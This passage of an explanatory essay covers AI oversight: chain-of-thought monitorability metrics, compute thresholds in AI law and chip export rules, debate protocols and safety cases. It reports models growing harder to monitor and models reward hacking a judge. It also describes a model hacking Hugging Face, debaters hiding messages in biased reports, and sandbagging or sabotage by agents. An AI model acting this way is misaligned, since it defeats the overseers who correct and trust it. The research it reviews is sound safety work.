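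OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) uses a more modest standard, monitorability, which it defines as how well an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Written reasoning can omit most of the computation and still be useful for this. The assistant's remark about the donor file would be enough for a monitor to stop the message, even if the remark did not explain how the model chose its wording or why it thought of the printer. But a long, accurate account of how the model formatted an email would not help a monitor looking for leaks.

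This definition leads to a measure that researchers can compute. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the main one, g-mean², as a simple product:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases that the monitor flags) × (share of good cases that it passes)

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0, even if it is right 99% of the time because 99% of cases are good. One that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. A monitor that flags 95% of bad cases and 1% of good ones scores 0.94, but if misconduct is rare, most of its alarms would still be false, as they were for the judge at the charity's supplier.

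The score describes a combination of model, monitor and tests, so a better monitor might extract more from the same text, and different tasks might give a different result. Researchers also need to know which cases are bad, and some evaluations establish this by altering something in a model's input and measuring how the monitor's verdicts respond. As with a planted objective, the alteration makes the test checkable, but the score may not carry over to misconduct that arises in other ways. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for the measure, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. They also added a way to filter out cases where random variation would swamp the effect of the alteration.

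OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, which is a good reason to keep reading them. The researchers also studied how monitorability changes with the amount of reasoning, reinforcement learning and *pretraining* (the initial training on large amounts of text), because a developer who doesn't know this could accidentally lose monitorability while improving a model in other ways.

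*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate written reasoning on *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly. Emmons and colleagues intend this as a measure of ordinary behaviour and say that it cannot replace tests of models that deliberately avoid detection. Written reasoning can be clear and sufficient to justify an answer even if the model reached that answer in another way. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* therefore adds a check on whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning.

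### What makes written reasoning harder to monitor

A monitor can read only what a model writes, so its usefulness depends partly on how much the model needs to write. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) followed up OpenAI's earlier work by studying two proxies. These are how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and *controllability*, which is how far a model can control what its written reasoning contains. A higher value of either suggests that the written reasoning may be less informative.

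Wang and colleagues found that better pretraining, measured by how accurately a model predicts text, improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to a model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase controllability. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, but they describe both reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. The proxies are also two steps removed from what developers want to establish, since they stand in for monitorability, which matters only because it helps to catch harmful actions.

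The evidence on controllability, or how well models can control their chains of thought, has also shifted within the year. In March 2026 OpenAI found that leading models had surprisingly little of this control and called this good news. Among openly available models, controllability rose with size but fell with training after pretraining. The November study found that some such training can raise it. The effect probably depends on the kind of training, so a developer can't assume that the March result holds for a new model.

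Individual models show the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which says that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it, and identifies no promising replacement. This forecast is gloomier than the measurements alone support, but the concern is practical. Wang and colleagues describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are its structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),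 written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

Developers can respond by relying more on activations, as Lindsey's team intends, or by trying to keep the written reasoning informative. The second approach needs care, because training a model against a monitor can degrade the signal the monitor depends on. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that uses no monitor during training. It rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output, meaning that reading the reasoning makes the output easier to predict. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. On models without that problem, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers.

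The reward is easier to compute than honesty, so the method needs no labels, but it is only a proxy for honesty. Reasoning that included the sentence "I will now send the donor file to the printer" would predict the output perfectly. A monitor that recognised the disclosure as a breach could then stop the message, but it could not tell from that sentence whether the assistant had made a mistake or was pursuing some other aim.

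## Thresholds in AI law and chip export rules

Governments usually have no access to a model's activations or written reasoning, and they must decide which models need oversight before anyone has tested them. Several laws therefore rely on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that training compute has been a reasonable proxy for capability because models improve predictably as it increases, people can measure and detect it, and only a few companies make the necessary chips. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, and regulators can compare it across firms and check it against chip and electricity records.

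The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations on decimal numbers). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

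The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a threshold ten times higher. Anyone who trains a model above it must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
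|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Legal effect | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Definition of a "frontier model" |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
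| Status in late 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

### Estimating training compute

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 10 trillion tokens of training text. The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total for this model is

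6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

which is just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe a second estimate, based on hardware, that regulators could compare with the first. If the company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity, it performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Training should then take about 35 days. If records from the data centre show 100 days, the company needs to explain the difference. This comparison works only for training runs that a company declares. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips.

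### What the count misses

If a better algorithm needed a third of the operations, the company could build an equally capable model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute, since a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models as methods improve.

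The company could also use *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's output. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the original, larger model generates all that text, that takes another 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The AI Act's recitals count computation used to generate synthetic data toward the threshold, but the total is still 5.2 × 10²⁴. It would exceed the threshold only if regulators also counted the larger model's own training.

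Finally, training compute excludes *inference*, the computation a model performs when it answers. The 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a user lets it reason for 100,000 tokens, repeats this 100 times and keeps the best answer, the model performs 10,000 times as many operations, but its training compute is unchanged. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, although each way of using extra inference eventually stops helping. None of the threshold regimes reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches duties to inference.

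A compute threshold would lose much of its appeal if it also counted inference, because users decide how much inference to use after a model is released. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained further to benefit from heavy inference. A regulator could still apply this lower threshold before release, but would have to judge which models it covers.

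Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a similar fix for *model expansion*, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. They assume this saves 20–76% of the computation and suggest halving the thresholds for expanded models. Halving covers savings of up to 50%, but a saving of 76% would reduce a 10²⁵-operation project to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the halved threshold.

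### Thresholds as a first filter

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute thresholds most useful as an initial way to identify models that need further evaluation. Defenders of these thresholds don't claim that they measure danger. Some errors in an initial filter are acceptable if somebody can correct them later. The AI Act lets the Commission do this by designating a capable model below the 10²⁵ threshold, amending the threshold, or accepting a provider's argument that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

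California's threshold is harder to correct. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the review must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The definition is therefore meant to be both checkable and up to date, and these aims can conflict.

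A government could instead test capability directly. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that US Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to define a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is a closer measure of capability than a count of operations, but a developer has to train a model before anyone can score it, and outsiders cannot check a classified test. Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped set up the government's testing centre, calls the benchmark a good first step and wants public tests alongside it.

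### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

US export controls provide the clearest record of a company designing products to fit a threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing military uses and surveillance. Officials cannot observe what a buyer will do with a chip, so the rule used specifications. It required a licence for a chip that met both of these conditions:

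- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a slower connection. The H800 later replaced the more powerful H100 in the same way.

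| Chip | Processing performance | Connection (GB per second) | Licence needed under the 2022 limits | Licence needed under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower connection was a handicap, but engineers could work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. With 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so V3 was also below the EU's threshold.

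In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, so a processing performance of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, it also restricted some less powerful ones based on their *performance density*, which is processing performance divided by chip area in square millimetres. The new limits covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly avoided both limits.

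The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, which suggests the revision partly worked. But the H20 could read its memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer. The revised limits therefore restricted training more effectively than inference, a gap they shared with the compute thresholds in AI law.

In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. By July, the government had told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In January 2026, BIS went further and began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. This range includes Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the H20's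 processing performance. The change came from a new decision about what China should be able to buy, so it is not evidence that anyone had found a better proxy.

Nvidia's redesigns were lawful and public. In 2022 the company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Companies have a reason to design products just below a published limit, and such a product is a problem only if it still provides what the rule was meant to withhold. The A800 arguably did, because its processing performance was unchanged.

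Investigators can pursue chip smuggling under the existing rule, whereas the government could act against the A800 only by changing the rule. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used false shipping papers to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

### Laws that name the target property

Other legal duties directly address the risks lawmakers fear. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation and loss of human control. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess the risk that a model will evade control or give expert help with weapons in ways that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

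Such laws still need definitions that officials can apply, and a definition can miss the event that people had in mind. In July 2026, news emerged that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Taylor writes that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the incident. This is probably because the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

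In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu examined whether outsiders could check the claims that such laws call for, in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments on a scale of access to a model. At the lowest level, a verifier can only query the model. Higher levels add documents, then activations and other internal data, then the full weights and training process. The highest level is inspection by a state with legal powers. They define the *audit gap* as the difference between the access an instrument's evidence requires and the access independent verifiers normally have.

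They judged that verifiers could partly check the claims under 16 of the instruments, given suitable access agreements. SB 53, its predecessor SB 1047, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems relied on access that verifiers don't have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did best because it mostly covers claims that tests can support. They did not rate the remaining instrument, a United Nations resolution.

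Their explanation depends on the type of claim:

| Claim | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or on errors under specified conditions | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The last two rows are absence claims, which a model could appear to satisfy by behaving well during tests. The table leaves out the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which is also an absence claim and matters a great deal for laws about catastrophic risk.

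The coding rests largely on the judgement of Seth and Sankarapu, who work at an AI company, Lexsi Labs. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and one of those four wrongly lists SB 53 as having no civil penalties. The law allows up to $1 million per violation. They also treat SB 53 as requiring claims about hidden objectives. The law never mentions these, and mostly requires developers to describe and summarise their own risk assessments. A developer can do that truthfully without proving that any risk is absent. The broader point about absence claims does not depend on these details, but the number of instruments in each category does.

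California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had stronger means of checking. It would have required an independent audit every year from 2026 and given the Attorney General access to the unredacted report. SB 53 at first included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that California kept the claims about catastrophic risk and dropped the means of verifying them. That is largely right, but SB 1047's audits would have checked compliance with the bill, and an auditor can more easily establish that a developer followed its safety plan than that the plan made the model safe.

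SB 53 also has a reasonable defence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules while waiting could leave people exposed, so a law that makes companies disclose evidence is a sensible first step. California may now restore some of what it dropped. In November 2026 the Governor announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Until the legislature acts, state law creates a voluntary system of auditors but doesn't require any developer to use one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

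More access would help only if verifiers had the staff and methods to use it. The Commission can now demand access to models, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what each kind of evidence can establish, and to set different standards for absence claims. They also propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of internal evidence:

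- A probe detects whether a request is of the forbidden kind.
- An experiment shows that disabling particular components weakens the refusals.
- A comparison shows that the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat the work in a sealed computing environment and publish the result, whatever it was. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce a convincing probe score, and they require three kinds of evidence partly to make this harder. They expect the simpler checks to be feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set for the largest models.

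The trial covers only claims that the verifier can settle using a set of test cases. "Refuses these requests" qualifies, but "has no hidden objective" does not unless someone narrows it. The proposal would therefore improve the evidence for some safety claims, but not for the ones that motivated it. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu recommend that lawmakers narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

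## Debate and safety cases as bridges from checkable evidence to important claims

Lawmakers who cannot get evidence for a large claim can narrow it, as Seth and Sankarapu recommend, or they could keep the claim and ask for it to be broken into pieces small enough to check. Researchers have developed two ways of breaking up a claim like this. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a disagreement that a person can settle. In a *safety case*, a developer explains in writing how test results and other evidence support the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use.

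### Reducing a million steps to one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

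| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

The judge only has to check the additions and decide whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. She could have put the error elsewhere, but if a total is wrong, at least one of the halves that add up to it must be wrong too.

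The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue with that half. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, about 20 halvings reduce a million-step calculation to a single step, and about 30 do the same for a billion steps.

A judge who checked one step at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single error. In a debate, Bob searches for the error, so the judge's one check is evidence about the whole calculation only if Bob can find an error and wants to point it out.

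In theory, debate with perfect play would let a judge limited to quick checks decide any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems needing an enormous number of steps but only a moderate amount of memory. A judge who sees one answer and one supporting argument can decide only questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because real systems do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

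Ordinary questions also divide less neatly than sums. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can now settle a small factual question, but a judge who had stopped one turn earlier would have chosen Alaska. Debate therefore depends on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested for each use.

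"AI Safety via Debate" proposes debate mainly as a way to train models. The judge's verdicts provide the reward, and the trained model can then answer questions without a debate. The hope is that a model that has learned to win debates by telling the truth will stay truthful outside them.

### Errors that neither side can find

One debater, Bob, may know that the other, Alice, is wrong without knowing where her error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with a number x that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to factor it on an ordinary computer.

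Alice claims that x is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, and she splits that range in half. One half contains a factor, but Bob can't tell which, so he has to guess correctly at every split. His chance of doing so over 20 splits would be about one in a million, and a 600-digit number would need about 1,000 splits. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can win without being more capable than Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

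*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents an earlier protocol that lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. The protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

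The 2025 paper keeps the division into parts but changes Bob's task:

1. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities that the sub-claims are true.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Throughout, Alice gains only if she correctly names the direction of an error, and a larger error earns her more.

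If Alice gives ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Bob doesn't have to find the error, and Alice gains very little by hiding it.

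An honest Alice can win if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If a proof has 100 steps and fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 100.

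The stability condition is hard to meet for long chains of reasoning. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the argument. When both halves of a calculation must be right, ρ is 2 at each level, so for 20 halvings the guaranteed payoff is about one two-millionth. The errors in Bob's estimates would have to be small enough not to obscure this payoff. Under the theorem's bounds, producing such estimates could take more work than checking all million steps. The protocol is better suited to conclusions with many independent supports.

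If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. An honest Bob can still prevent a false claim from winning, on average, with not much more computation than Alice uses. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

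The theory assumes that people answer the final small question correctly. In recent experiments, the judge has the harder task of reading a whole debate and then ruling on the original question.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, participants heard from one AI adviser that had been told which answer to defend.

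| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People with one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People judging a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People judging alone, then voting | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 judging a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but about half of the gain for people judging alone only brought them up to the 50% that a coin toss would score. The group with one adviser started at a higher level, which makes the two changes harder to compare. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant improvement, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance.

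Style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, fallacies, length or a strong first impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

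That figure comes from conditions that favoured manipulation. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. Debate is supposed to protect against fallacies by letting the opponent point them out, but here the opponent had no chance to do so. However, a system trained over thousands of debates could find more effective tricks than these.

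For AI judges, the benefit of debate seems to depend on whether the critic can tell the judge something it would otherwise miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a weaker model judging a stronger one's answers. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

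Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in its intended role, as a source of training rewards, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held up. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

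In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from fully explaining difficult points. Kenton and colleagues expect models trained by debate to exploit the judge unless developers add such limits. They could see the problem because mathematics has an answer key, which the tasks that most need debate would lack.

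None of these four studies used repeated halving, the part of the proposal that makes a million-step argument checkable, so they provide little evidence about it.

### True statements that carry a second message

A debate that ends in the right verdict may still influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can show this using only true statements. But many sets of true statements would show it, and the debater can choose ones that suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage. No one checks that suggestion, because the judge was asked only whether the bridge is unsafe.

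They prove a more limited result about a version of the 2023 protocol. In this version, a debater reports, at each step of a calculation, the probability that the next digit is 1 rather than 0, and loses if the opponent shows that a report is too inaccurate. A debater with a second aim can shift every report slightly upwards if some hidden fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove that sufficiently small shifts hardly change the chance of winning, while the information about the hidden fact builds up over many steps.

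To see why, suppose the correct probability is 50% at every step and the debater reports 51% or 49%. The digits are then drawn using the reported probability. Someone who counted the 1s could guess the hidden fact correctly about 58% of the time after 100 steps and about 98% of the time after 10,000. The paper's proof requires much smaller shifts, below about 1 in 2,400, so 98% accuracy would take nearly six million steps.

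The theorems measure how much the record reveals, whether or not the judge notices. They don't prove that a debater could change the judge's beliefs as in the bridge example. The reports are also slightly inaccurate, though within the permitted error. An appendix comes closer to the bridge example, describing a search with several correct answers where a system can send a message by choosing which one to return.

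Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, letting the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps. Averaging over more steps makes a steady shift easier to detect but gives the judge more to check. The proof covers only a debater who keeps shifting in the same direction, so it does not rule out other ways of sending a message.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe their three components. A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, *evidence* is something like a test result or a proof, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. A large claim usually rests on several sub-claims. The charity might write a very short safety case for its email assistant:

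| Part | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No confidential donor information will leak through the assistant this year | No direct check |
| Sub-claim | The assistant can send information only to approved addresses | A proof about the surrounding software |
| Sub-claim | Approved recipients get only what they are entitled to see | Staff review a sample of messages |
| Argument | If both sub-claims are true, the top claim is true | Judgement |

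No instrument checks the last row. Information could leak even if both sub-claims were true, for instance if a thief broke into the printing firm's mailbox. Staff must also judge whether a sample of past messages is good enough evidence about next month's messages.

In older industries, engineers can support these steps with a precise design and a long record of known failures. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update a model without its customers having control over the change. A safety case can therefore stop applying even if nobody at the charity changes anything.

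Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine the two methods. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent by debate and then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
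2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The prover-estimator theorem supports the second claim if its conditions hold and the human judgements are reliable enough. The first claim has no comparable support. An agent might deliberately avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for ruling this out. They support the fourth claim by restricting the agent to research in an isolated data centre that is regularly reset, where a few errors should do limited damage. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, but their sketch identifies what is missing.

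### Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which is easier to show than that it had no such aims.

In 2026 six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case, with little involvement from DeepMind. Their report is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It describes an argument with two branches. Let H mean that the model causes severe harm, S that it is as good at acting undetected as the most skilled people, and A that it has enough *situational awareness*, or knowledge of its own circumstances. The argument is then:

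if H, then S and A

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The logic is valid, so if the first two lines are true, the conclusion must be too. DeepMind supported the first line with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on stand-in tasks. The tests have definite scores, but deciding whether either line is true of a model in use takes judgement.

The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit but found its top claim too vague to assess. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In the text, DeepMind more cautiously calls the model "almost certainly incapable" and often limits the claim to harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of about $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not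 tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

They then challenged the first line of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this and offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of over $460 million in 45 minutes.

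The CrowdStrike example is a good objection to the diagram's broad claim, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about scheming, because the update was an accident. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

On the second line, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, which could make both sets of tests misleading. The two reassuring results are therefore weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

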